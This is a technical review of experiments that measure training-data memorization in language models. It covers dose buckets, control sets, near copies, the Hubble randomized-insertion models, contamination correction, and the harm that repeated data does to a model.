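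There are far too many possible near copies to check one by one, so Cooper and colleagues had the software keep the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the final ones that were close enough to the original. The total is a minimum because it leaves out near copies the search missed. For OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, including near copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%.

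### Other text before the prompt

People often put instructions or retrieved documents before the text they want a model to continue. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this added text changes extraction. They took 50,000 random passages from the web-page part of the Pile and measured the probability that three chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, assigned to each passage's 32-token suffix. They tested each passage with the prefix alone, with a related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before it.

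A suffix counted as extractable if its probability was above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. At that probability, an attacker would need about six million attempts for an even chance of success. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model show how much prefix length matters. The last two columns are calculated from the reported totals and overlaps.

| Prefix | Extractable alone | Extractable after a related document | Lost | Gained |
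|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |

The added document made extraction less likely overall when the prefixes were short. With long prefixes, most results stayed the same, and slightly more passages became extractable than stopped being extractable. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context mostly suppresses extraction, but two of their three models did not show this at 128 tokens. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold.

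The study had no control texts, and some of its examples are easy to predict. One prompt consisted of a website's error messages for lines 600 and 602 of a program, and the suffix was the same message for line 604. The results may therefore be stable partly because some of the text was predictable rather than memorized. Still, these models could usually continue a passage from 128 tokens of the original, even when other text came before those tokens.

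Chat formatting had a much larger effect. When the researchers put the prefix in a user's message and measured the probability of the suffix as the assistant's reply, extraction fell substantially in every model. A bucket experiment on a chat model should therefore score the suffix as a direct continuation of the prefix, as in training. Otherwise, it may detect little memorization at any number of repetitions.

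### Balancing the buckets before training

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, took more care than most to make their buckets comparable. They first trained a model on web pages alone and measured its perplexity on 4,096-token excerpts from Project Gutenberg. From each book they kept the excerpt that this model predicted worst, in order to avoid passages already familiar from the web. They then removed near duplicates and excerpts with a perplexity above 500, which were mostly indexes and scanning errors. This left 33,720 excerpts, which they divided into 12 buckets of 2,810 with between 1 and 128 exposures.

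The researchers balanced the buckets so that their average perplexities all fell between 36.8952 and 36.8958. Random assignment alone would have left chance differences. For example, if the excerpts' perplexities had a standard deviation of 30, the averages of two random buckets would typically differ by about 0.8 with 2,810 excerpts in each, and by about 3 with 200.

One way to combine balance with randomness is to rank the excerpts by perplexity, take them twelve at a time, and randomly assign one to each bucket. If perplexity before training has a correlation of ρ with the score after training, good balancing leaves a share of about

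1 − ρ²

of the chance variance between buckets. With ρ = 0.95 this is about 10%, roughly the same benefit as subtracting a measurement taken before training. Balancing could have prevented the problem that Bordt and Pawelczyk suspected in their benchmark experiment, where the bucket with four exposures may have contained easier questions.

Matching excerpts by perplexity cannot replace randomization, because two texts with the same perplexity may still differ in how easily a model memorizes them. A table of numbers and a page of dialect, for example, could be equally hard to predict at first but respond differently to repetition. Groups with the same average perplexity can also have different spreads, since a few very hard excerpts strongly affect the average. In continued pretraining, researchers can measure perplexity with the starting checkpoint itself, so matching also balances prior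 exposure to the extent that this exposure affects prediction.

### Ordinary and fill-in-the-middle training

Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to complete a gap, which is useful for editing code. The software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, adding special markers to show where each part belongs. The model then learns to predict the middle from the text on both sides.

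von Arx and Dieudonné trained two 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 103 billion tokens each, one in the ordinary way and one with fill-in-the-middle. In the second model's data, they rearranged half of the web pages and all of the book excerpts, cutting each copy of an excerpt at different points. They then tested both models with ordinary prompts of 100 tokens from ten random places in every excerpt, and counted a 32-token continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

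The ordinary model passed 3,279 of the 337,200 tests (0.97%), and the fill-in-the-middle model passed 2,230 (0.66%). But the fill-in-the-middle model had the higher average ROUGE-L score, 0.198 compared with 0.190. It more often reproduced parts of a passage, while the ordinary model more often assigned high probability to every token.

As the number of exposures increased, extraction from the ordinary model rose quickly and then levelled off. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model rose more steadily and was higher than from the ordinary model at 128 exposures. With longer continuations, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more exposures to overtake the ordinary model. Which kind of training causes more memorization therefore depends on the number of exposures, the length of the continuation and how memorization is measured.

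A likely reason is that, at the same dose, the ordinary model was trained on each passage in the same order every time, while the other was trained on it cut in different places, so any particular arrangement was repeated less often. Since von Arx and Dieudonné trained only one model of each kind at this size, their narrow confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. The intervals also treat the ten tests per excerpt as more independent than they probably are.

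Recall was again much better from the beginning of an excerpt than from random places, so the low extraction rates partly reflect where the prompts started. The researchers packed documents into 16,384-token windows here, so most excerpts did not start a window. If the software kept packed documents from influencing one another, as this packing format allows, each excerpt still had no preceding context. The beginning of the document would then matter more than the beginning of the window, and prompts starting at an article's first token would remain comparable across buckets with this packing.

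## Hubble: randomized insertions throughout pretraining

Researchers need complete training runs with randomized repetition counts to find out how far results from short continued-pretraining runs apply to full training. *Hubble*, released in October 2025, provides such runs at two model sizes and two corpus sizes, along with matching models trained without the inserted texts.

### Eight models and six doses

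The main experiment has eight models, one for every combination of three choices:

- 1 or 8 billion parameters
- 100 or 500 billion training tokens
- ordinary web pages only (the "standard" models), or the same pages with inserted texts (the "perturbed" models)

The models closely follow the Llama 3 architecture. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so training took 48,000 steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger one. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one.

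Hubble's developers chose the inserted texts to represent three risks.

| Risk | Inserted texts | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles; one of two paraphrases of the same sentence | Loss on the passage; which paraphrase the model finds more probable |
| Privacy | Biographies of invented people, openings of European court cases, chats | Whether the model can supply a missing personal detail |
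| Contaminated benchmarks | Questions with answers from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, PopQA and two newer test sets | Mainly accuracy |

Hubble randomly assigned each text a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, although some smaller collections skipped the doses of 4 and 64. It aimed for more than 1,000 texts at doses 0 and 1, where effects are small and hard to detect, and used about a tenth as many at dose 256 as at dose 1. By its approximate ratios, texts at dose 256 make up under 2% of all texts but half of all insertions.

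The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Each batch contained an average of 17 insertions in the shorter runs and 3.4 in the longer ones. By contrast, the test articles in the Llama experiment with Wikipedia articles filled about a third of each batch.

To make the assigned doses accurate, the developers searched the corpus for the texts they planned to insert and removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. For passages of more than 40 tokens, they searched for matching sequences half as long as the passage, so a document that quoted less than half of a passage could stay. Short benchmark questions would have matched too many documents, so the developers dropped those questions instead of removing the documents. Reworded copies may remain in the corpus, but random assignment spreads them over all the doses.

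### How a text enters the training data

A training sequence usually consists of several documents joined together, with a marker after each one. The developers inserted a text as follows:

1. They picked a random sequence from the standard training data and a gap between two of its documents.
2. They placed the text in the gap, with markers on both sides.
3. They trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the inserted text.

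No sequence received more than one insertion. The average insertion was about 98 tokens long, so the perturbed model's batches were nearly identical to the standard model's.

Ordinary documents are often split across training sequences, but inserted texts never are, so the model always trained on an inserted text from its first token. This probably makes inserted texts easier to recall than an average web page, since Xu and colleagues found that models reproduce a text best from the point where it began in training.

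### Why a control set and a control model are better together

Let P_d be the perturbed model's average score on texts with dose d, and S_d the standard model's average score on the same texts. The standard model never trained on any of them. These averages allow four useful comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| P_d − P₀ | Effect of d exposures, plus any difference in difficulty between the buckets |
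| P_d − S_d | Effect of d exposures, plus spillover from the other inserted texts |
| P₀ − S₀ | Spillover |
| S_d − S₀ | Difference in difficulty between the buckets |

An experiment with only a control set has the first comparison, and one with only a control model has the second. With both, researchers can calculate

(P_d − P₀) − (S_d − S₀)

which removes spillover and differences in difficulty, provided that spillover raises all the buckets equally. It has the same form as the difference-in-differences estimator of Lesci and colleagues, with a second model in place of a measurement before training. Random variation between the two runs also cancels out if it shifts every bucket by the same amount. The developers trained only one pair of models for each size and corpus, so this variation remains unmeasured.

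ELLie, one of the newer test sets, shows that a control set can be misleading when used alone. It tests whether a model understands sentences that leave out words. The standard models answered almost none of its questions correctly, while the perturbed models answered over half of those with dose zero. Many of the questions share their first sentence with others, and the randomization put some of each group in the control set and others in buckets with many copies. Compared with this control set alone, training would seem to have had little effect. Comparison with the standard models revealed the problem, and the developers no longer consider ELLie usable for studying the effect of the dose. Assigning each group of related questions to a single dose would have prevented the problem.

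The biographies have a milder form of the problem. They all follow one template, and the perturbed models assigned higher probability to biographies with dose zero than the standard models did. Some of the improvement on a repeated biography therefore comes from training on other people's biographies.

### The same dose in a larger corpus

Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a text less strongly than models trained on 100 billion tokens that saw the same number of copies. Hubble calls this dilution and reports it on nearly all its tests. Bordt and colleagues had already found the effect for benchmark questions, and Hubble extends the finding to books and biographies. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the 1-billion-parameter ones.

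An inserted text was in one of the 1,024 sequences in its batch whatever the size of the corpus, so each exposure had about the same weight in its update. A smaller share of the batch therefore cannot explain dilution. The runs differed in the amount of training between and after the exposures. With 16 copies, the model saw a text about every 3,000 steps in the shorter run and every 15,000 in the longer one, and the time since the last exposure was also about five times as long.

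The developers conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. The forgetting curve of Chang and colleagues, which leaves a share a · log₁₀(τ/t) of each gain after t steps, suggests why. If each exposure adds one unit of log-probability and a text returns every s steps for longer than τ steps, old gains fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the total settles at about

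aτ / (s ln 10)

With d copies spread over N steps, s is N/d, so the total is

aτd / (N ln 10)

Memorization of an inserted text depends only on the number of copies divided by the length of training. A corpus five times as large would need five times as many copies for the same level of memorization.

The rule cannot hold for a run much shorter than τ, because little has faded by the end and the total depends mostly on the number of exposures. In the Llama experiment, six exposures fell within 13 million tokens. At the same relative frequency, a text would have about 46,000 copies in Hubble's 100-billion-token corpus. Under the forgetting curve with the OLMo values a = 0.25 and τ = 25,000, six exposures seven steps apart would leave 4.6 units in a test seven steps after the last one. Leaving as much would take about 90 evenly spaced copies in the 100-billion-token run and about 430 in the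 500-billion-token run.

Even these figures look too high for verbatim recall. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced under 1% of the article endings after six exposures, while Hubble's model of the same size began to reproduce Wikipedia passages at 16 copies in the smaller corpus. The two tests used different texts and prompts, so one result can't be converted exactly into the other. But exposures in quick succession probably add less than the simple sum assumes, perhaps because the later ones make much the same correction to the model. A short run therefore exaggerates how much of each gain lasts, and may also understate how much a model would learn from the same number of well-spaced exposures.

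Hubble's models would allow a direct test. Allegro Lab, which created them, has published the intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states as well as the final models. Researchers could load a standard model's checkpoint, train it on the same passages at the same doses within 50 steps, and compare the result with the perturbed model, which saw those passages spread throughout pretraining.

### Early and late insertion

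Six more 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, received the inserted texts during only part of the run. One received them in the first half, one in the second half, and the other four each in a different quarter. The total number of copies of each text stayed the same.

When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than the model with copies spread over the whole run. Across checkpoints, the models' scores on texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing, peaked once the last ones had appeared, and then declined wherever training continued.

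Weight decay alone would not have erased the early texts. The formula used by Bordt and colleagues, with the published learning rates and a decay strength of 0.1, implies that 35% to 53% of an update from the first quarter of training remains in the parameters at the end. Training on other text for another 36,000 steps must have overwritten the rest of what the tests could detect.

The result for the last quarter is more surprising because the learning rate had by then fallen below a quarter of its peak, so each late exposure changed the parameters much less than an early one. Having less training afterwards evidently mattered more than the smaller updates, which agrees with the recency effect that Lesci and colleagues found in Pythia. However, concentrating the copies in a quarter of the run also brought them four times as close together (every 47 steps instead of every 188 for a text with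 256 copies), so the comparison with evenly spread copies combines the effects of recency and spacing. Comparing one quarter with another holds spacing constant, but the learning rate still differs.

Continued pretraining with an immediate test is most like insertion in the last quarter of pretraining, but more extreme. The Llama models had at most 50 steps to forget an article, and their learning rate was at its peak when the test articles first appeared. Their match rates therefore probably overstate how much a model would retain from the same exposures early or midway through pretraining. Experiments that continue training on ordinary text after the last exposure, as Bordt and colleagues did with OLMo-7B for 25,000 steps, are closer to early insertion.

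Hubble recommends placing sensitive data early in training. The evidence comes from models with 1 billion parameters, and larger models forget more slowly. The advice also assumes that the data does not appear again later in training, which is hard to guarantee for anything widely copied on the web.

### Loss and extraction

In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough for a statistically significant improvement in loss. Verbatim extraction showed a difference only from 16 copies onwards. The extraction test gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and required it to produce the next 100 without an error.

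A gain too small to change the exact match rate can still lower the loss. If training raised the probability of every correct token from 0.10 to 0.12, the loss would fall by 0.18, but no passage would pass a test that requires 100 correct tokens in a row. The four-copy bucket generally had about twice as many texts as the 16-copy bucket, so a shortage of texts is unlikely to explain the missing effect.

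*Position* cites Hubble in support of the view that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. The extraction results fit that view, but they do not rule out learning from fewer copies. A model trained on one of two paraphrases of a sentence began to prefer that version at four copies.

The prompt matters as much as the measure. Each invented biography gives a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and random 32-character identifier. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse if it contained only the name. The models could write the identifier after the full biography but not after the name alone. A test with one kind of prompt therefore gives a lower limit on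 what the model has memorized.

Memorization differed only slightly with book popularity and model depth. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular books slightly better than passages from unpopular ones, while the 1-billion-parameter models memorized both about equally. Among models with about 1.2 billion parameters, the 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model slightly less.

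### Checking for interference

The perturbed models trained on all the inserted texts together, so a much-repeated benchmark question might have affected memorization of a book passage. To check, the developers trained three 1-billion-parameter models, one with only the copyright texts inserted, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the benchmark questions. Each performed about the same on its own kind of text as the model trained on all three.

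This makes interference between different kinds of text unlikely at this size and these low shares of the data. It cannot rule out spillover between texts of the same kind, because each of the three models trained on all the texts of its kind. ELLie and the biographies show that such spillover did occur. Researchers could measure it for book passages, for example, by training another model on a random half of the passages and comparing its results on the other half with the standard model's.

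### Paraphrased copies

For two more perturbed models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the developers replaced the identical copies of the biographies and MMLU questions with paraphrases by GPT-4.1-mini. Each copy was worded differently, and a program checked that every biography still contained all the personal details.

When the prompt included the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the correct detail 100% of the time after training on identical copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. But when the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases chose correctly more often if the biographies had been repeated many times. Identical copies helped most when the test resembled the training text, while paraphrases helped the model connect a detail directly with a person. The advantage of paraphrases depended on model size and on the test, since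 the 1-billion-parameter model trained on them could not write out the details.

Training on paraphrased MMLU questions, by contrast, did not help. Both models scored no better than guessing on the original questions, however many paraphrases they had trained on. The models may have been too weak for the format, which requires choosing a letter, so this result does not establish that rewording removes the effect of contamination. The standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 54% after 500 billion. Training on the paraphrases in the 500-billion-token corpus would be a better test.

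### Contaminated test sets

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. This is consistent with the extraction results, since answering a question takes less exposure than reciting a text.

Training on some questions rarely helped with others from the same test set. On questions with dose zero, the perturbed models did slightly better than the standard models on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, but worse on WinoGrande. Every WinoGrande question has a twin in which a small change makes the other answer correct. The developers trained the models on only one question from each pair, so they could test them on the other. The perturbed models did worse on twins of questions they had trained on than on unrelated new questions, probably because they repeated the memorized answer.

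If those twins had been in the control set, they would have lowered its score and made the effect of the dose look larger. ELLie's related questions had the opposite effect. Removing near duplicates is therefore necessary even when the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

Models could also fail to answer a memorized question correctly in a new format. When the developers inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice but tested the models with fill-in-the-blank versions, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

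### Randomized controls for membership inference

Researchers often test membership inference methods on older texts that the model trained on and newer texts that it did not. As with the Nikkei articles, a method can then succeed by detecting when a text was written. A classifier that never uses the model may even do better than a real membership test, so *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) checked for such differences between the two sets of texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) presents a benchmark designed to control for them across several stages of training.

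Hubble randomly selected which texts the model trained on, so they don't differ systematically from the texts left out. The table gives the probability that a passage the model trained on has a lower loss than one with dose zero, for unpopular books and models trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

| Copies | 1 billion parameters, perturbed | 8 billion, perturbed | 8 billion, standard |
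|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 53.9% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 55.2% | 73.2% | 49.5% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 99.6% | 54.0% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 54.5% |

The standard model trained on none of these passages, so the last column shows only how the buckets differ in difficulty. At one copy, the standard model reaches 52.2%, so the perturbed model's 53.9% on the same passages is even weaker evidence of memorization than it appears. The four-copy bucket was slightly harder than the control set, so the perturbed model's score there slightly understates memorization. The deviation at 256 copies could be due to chance, which would typically shift the figure by about 3 percentage points with 100 passages in that bucket and 2,800 in the control set.

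The developers also used the randomly assigned copy counts to test unlearning, which tries to remove particular texts from a model's memory without retraining it from scratch. They targeted half of the texts inserted 256 times and checked whether the model retained the other half. All three methods weakened memory of the texts they should have preserved, and none matched the standard model on the targets while leaving the rest intact.

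### Correcting benchmark scores with known insertions

A developer who inserts some test questions on purpose can use them to estimate how much accidental contamination has inflated a score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried this with Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models, using the standard model's accuracy as the correct answer. Their best general method gives each question the score

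c · q + (1 − c) · y

Here y is 1 if the contaminated model answered the question correctly and 0 if not, c is the estimated probability that the model trained on the question, and q is the estimated probability that an uncontaminated model would answer it correctly. The estimate c comes from a membership score, converted to a probability using the known insertions, and q comes from another language model's answers.

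In simulated MMLU tests with 30% of the questions contaminated at random, each with 64 or 256 copies, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by 13.1 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to 1.8 points. With only one copy of each contaminated question, the uncorrected error was 1.8 points and the correction increased it slightly, because membership scores barely separate such questions from clean ones.

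Estimating c took only about ten known insertions because the method fits just two numbers, but estimating q took several hundred questions. The method was much less accurate when contamination was not random. If the contaminated questions were the hard ones, correction reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4. To isolate contamination, Wei and colleagues used the standard model's answers for all the clean questions, so their simulation leaves out any spillover from the inserted questions to the rest of the test.

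## How repeated text affects the rest of the model and the control set

Every comparison between a repeated bucket and a control set assumes that training on one text doesn't affect how the model does on another, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. A vaccine trial can violate this assumption when vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours. The unvaccinated group then stays healthier too, so the vaccine looks less effective than it is.

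With n texts that have doses d₁ to dₙ, the score of text i could depend on every dose:

Yᵢ(d₁, …, dₙ)

The assumption is that only dᵢ matters. If it fails and the effects simply add up, the difference between a bucket with dose d and the control set is

f(d) + s_d − s₀

where f(d) is the effect of a text's own exposures, s_d is the average spillover onto the repeated bucket and s₀ is the average spillover onto the control set. Spillover cancels out only if it is the same for both. If it harms the control set more, repetition looks more effective than it is, and if it helps the control set more, repetition looks less effective.

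### Harm to the whole model

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, showed that a small amount of repeated text can make a model worse at predicting other text. They trained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small subset that appeared many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters about as poor at predicting new text as a model half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny one thousands of times, did less damage.

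They suggest an explanation based on a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose that the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% perfectly, but becomes as poor as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is still below 2.0, so training can favour memorization even though memorization makes the model worse on new text. With few repeats, the model does not train on the subset often enough to memorize it, and memorizing a tiny subset takes up little of the model's capacity.

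The damage was worst for copying, the ability to reuse something from earlier in the same text. With 3% repeated tokens and the most harmful number of repeats, models did as badly on ordinary text as if they had lost at most 15% of their parameters. On a paragraph that appeared 11 times in a row, they did as badly as models a third of their size. This could affect extraction tests, because the end of an article often repeats names from its beginning. A model with this damage would get more of those names wrong in the control articles.

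Hernandez and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for every model, so the small models had far more text for their size than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues instead increased the amount of text with model size. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages, using 0.25 to 4 times the compute-optimal amount of text. In every run with repetition, 10% of the tokens came from a pool of documents that each appeared R times. The researchers varied R between runs, up to 20,000, and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens of held-out text.

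The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, R. At this peak, it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than the loss of a model trained without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The peak occurred at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and about 155 for the largest.

A model needs a lot of extra training to lower its loss by a few percent, so even these small increases represent a lot of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues converted each increase into compute using a curve fitted to the losses of models trained without repetition. At 155 repeats, the 344-million-parameter model was only as good as one trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the compute. Repetition therefore wasted about a third of its training compute, although the repeated documents made up only a tenth of the tokens. The smallest model's loss matched that of a model trained on unrepeated text with 19% of the compute.

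The percentages are uncertain because the curve is based on only six models, with one run per setting. The peak is better supported because it appeared at every model size. The effect in much larger models is less clear. In the fitted trend, the most harmful number of repeats is almost inversely proportional to model size. This trend cannot hold for a model with 70 billion parameters, because it would put the number below one.

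### Why dose and pool size are linked

The peak does not show the effect of the number of repeats alone. If a run has T tokens and a share f of them comes from a pool of D distinct tokens that each appear R times, then

fT = D × R

The 344-million-parameter model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, of which about 690 million were repeated text. The pool of repeated text contained about 4.5 million distinct tokens at 155 repeats and would have contained only 450,000 at 1,550. More repeats therefore meant less text to memorize, which helps explain why the damage shrank again when R was very high.

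*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a different case, in which models make several passes over a fixed pool and the total amount of training grows with each pass. It reports that the harm from repetition, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, grew faster than the number of repeats. The harm grew most steeply for large models and small pools. Whether it peaks or keeps growing can therefore depend on what researchers hold constant.

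The same constraint applies to bucket experiments. Suppose a run of 1 billion tokens includes 500 articles of 2,000 tokens, each repeated 10 times, and the researchers want to test 100 exposures instead.

| Design | Articles | Exposures | Length of run | Share of repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 10 | 1 billion tokens | 1% |
| Higher dose only | 500 | 100 | 1 billion tokens | 10% |
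| Higher dose, fewer articles | 50 | 100 | 1 billion tokens | 1% |
| Higher dose, longer run | 500 | 100 | 10 billion tokens | 1% |

Raising only the dose makes repeated text a tenth of the training data, which may harm the model. Using fewer articles avoids this but makes the estimate less precise, and a longer run takes ten times the compute. Separate runs with different doses therefore always differ in some other way too. Putting all the doses in one run helps because every bucket is then measured on the same model, so any damage to the model is common to all of them.

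### The same peak in a simple regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, which suggests that it does not depend on how language models work. Their regression could use only some of the variables that determine the outcome. For example, a regression might predict house prices from floor area, age and other features of the building, but not from location. A small house by a lake may be expensive because of the lake. In a large sample of different houses, such cases roughly cancel out. But if the data contain 100 copies of that listing, the regression will attribute the high price to the house's other features, and its predictions for other houses will get worse.

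A few copies of a listing have little influence. If a handful of listings have thousands of copies each, a regression with many variables can fit them almost exactly and still fit the other houses fairly well. The harm is greatest in between, when the repeated listings carry a lot of weight and there are too many of them to fit without distorting the rest. The regression leaves out almost everything specific to language models, so we can conclude only that repetition can produce this peak in harm, not how large the peak should be.

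### What harm does to the comparison

Suppose repetition raises the loss on control texts from 2.50 to 2.58, while the loss on the repeated bucket falls to 1.50. The difference between the two groups is 1.08. But a model trained without the repeated articles would have a loss of 2.50 on comparable texts, so repetition lowered the loss on the repeated bucket by only 1.00. The other 0.08 is the increase in loss on the control texts.

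The harm would cancel out if it affected the repeated and control texts equally. This is plausible at low doses, when the model still predicts the repeated texts mainly through its general ability. Once it has memorized them, it relies less on that ability to predict them, so the harm affects the control texts more. With exact match rates, the control score could also fall because the model forgets articles it could recite before the experiment.

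Continued training on repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained existing models for 100 epochs on a single string of random letters. The loss on Wikipedia text rose from about 2.7 to 2.9 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi model, it rose from about 2.4 to between 15 and 30, so the model could hardly predict ordinary text.

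When Speicher and colleagues mixed the random string with Wikipedia text, the loss on the test text fell instead, to about 2.45 in Pythia and 2.35 in Phi. Ordinary text evidently protects a model, but the test text came from the same Wikipedia dataset as the training text, so training on Wikipedia could have hidden some remaining harm. Comparison with a control model trained on the same articles without the string would have revealed any such harm.

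To check for general harm in a bucket experiment, researchers can compare the model with a control model on text unrelated to any bucket. Without a second model, they can watch for the loss on the repeated text approaching zero, which is when Hernandez and colleagues found that the damage peaked. This check would have been useful in the Wikipedia experiment, where the test articles filled about 34% of the batches in the second half of training and the 70-billion-parameter models learned to finish many of them.

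Training on ordinary text after the last exposure probably reduces the harm but may not remove it. Hernandez and colleagues took a model trained on 90% repeated tokens and trained it further on computer code. The model soon lost most of what it had memorized, but for several billion tokens it predicted code worse than a model pretrained on unrepeated text.

### Near copies give the control set a hidden dose

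A control text has a true dose of zero only if the training data contain nothing very similar to it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much near copies contribute to memorization. They used a language model to write 100 sequences of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into a public-domain book. They trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch and ran a membership inference test on the original sequences.

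With ten exact copies of a training sequence, the test had a 90% chance of ranking it above an unseen one. With one exact copy and nine near copies that each differed in four of the 100 tokens, the chance was 87%. One exact copy alone gave 59%, so the near copies accounted for most of the memorization. When the near copies differed in 32 tokens, the chance was still 68%.

In a larger study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, expressed the value of a near copy as a fraction of an exact one. They continued the pretraining of four models with 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters or similar sizes, and also trained comparison models on different numbers of exact copies. If the original and m − 1 near copies have the same effect as ν exact copies, each near copy is worth

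ρ = (ν − 1) / (m − 1)

In one run, the original and nine versions, each with ten tokens replaced, had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each near copy was therefore worth, on average, (6.36 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.6 of an exact copy.

| Difference from the 100-token original | Value of one near copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between each block of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
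| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones often made a sequence nonsensical, but such a copy was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. Near copies also made the models' continuations more similar to the original, so the effect also appears outside loss-based tests.

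These values can be used to estimate how much a near copy distorts a bucket experiment. Suppose a control article has a near copy in the bucket with six exposures, and each exposure to it counts as 0.6 of an exact copy. The control article then receives the equivalent of about 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 exposures, so the experiment compares six exposures with 3.6 instead of zero. This is only a rough estimate, because Shilov and colleagues always included the original once and did not test near copies of a text that the model had never trained on.

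Wikipedia contains many articles that follow almost the same template. The developers of SlimPajama, a training corpus, had already removed near-identical documents, but Shilov and colleagues still found a series of these articles about French communes, with a different name and a few different details in each. Random assignment would scatter them across all the buckets, including the control set.

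Near copies also affect studies that count duplicates in existing corpora, because exact counts like those of Carlini and colleagues can miss them. In a 2024 study, Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 sequences that each occurred between 32 and about 1,000 times in the Pile. Almost 30% of them also had at least one near copy that differed in no more than four tokens, and 10% had more near copies than exact ones. The true figures are probably higher, because the search for near copies covered only sequences that themselves occurred at least twice. A randomly chosen article usually has far fewer near copies than these widely repeated sequences.

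A search for exact matches misses many near copies. When the four replacements were evenly spread, the longest passage shared by any two versions of a sequence averaged 41 tokens, while many deduplication tools look for matches of at least 50. Searching by edit distance, as Bordt and colleagues did with benchmark questions, would find more near copies.

A second control set from another source can reveal spillover that the search missed. For example, researchers could use Wikipedia articles and recent news reports as controls. They would test the experimental model and a control model on both sets, with the control model having trained on other Wikipedia articles instead of the repeated ones. If the experimental model did better than the control model on the Wikipedia controls but not on the news reports, the repeated articles probably helped it predict similar text. If it did worse on both,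 repetition probably harmed its general ability. With Wikipedia controls alone, the two effects could cancel out and make the control score look normal.

### Memorization gets faster with practice

Training on some texts can also change how quickly a model memorizes others. A control set cannot show this effect because the model never trains on the control texts.

Speicher and colleagues found this effect with strings of 1,024 random letters, which the models could not have learned during their original training. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on one string for 50 epochs, then on a second string for 50 epochs, and so on. The model needed 29 epochs to predict 99% of the letters in a string correctly if it had not memorized any others, but only eight after 15 other strings. It forgot earlier strings as it learned new ones, although it forgot them more slowly later in the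 sequence. Other models also memorized strings faster with practice.

A model trained on a random string learns which letters the string contains as well as their order. Pythia's accuracy first rose to the level of a random guess among those letters, which is 50% for two letters and about 4% for 26. It stayed there for several epochs before the model began to memorize the order. Knowing which letters are used would help just as much with a new string of the same kind, so a control set of such strings would correct for it. But the improvement with practice came in the later stage, when the model was memorizing individual letters, and Speicher and colleagues do not know why.

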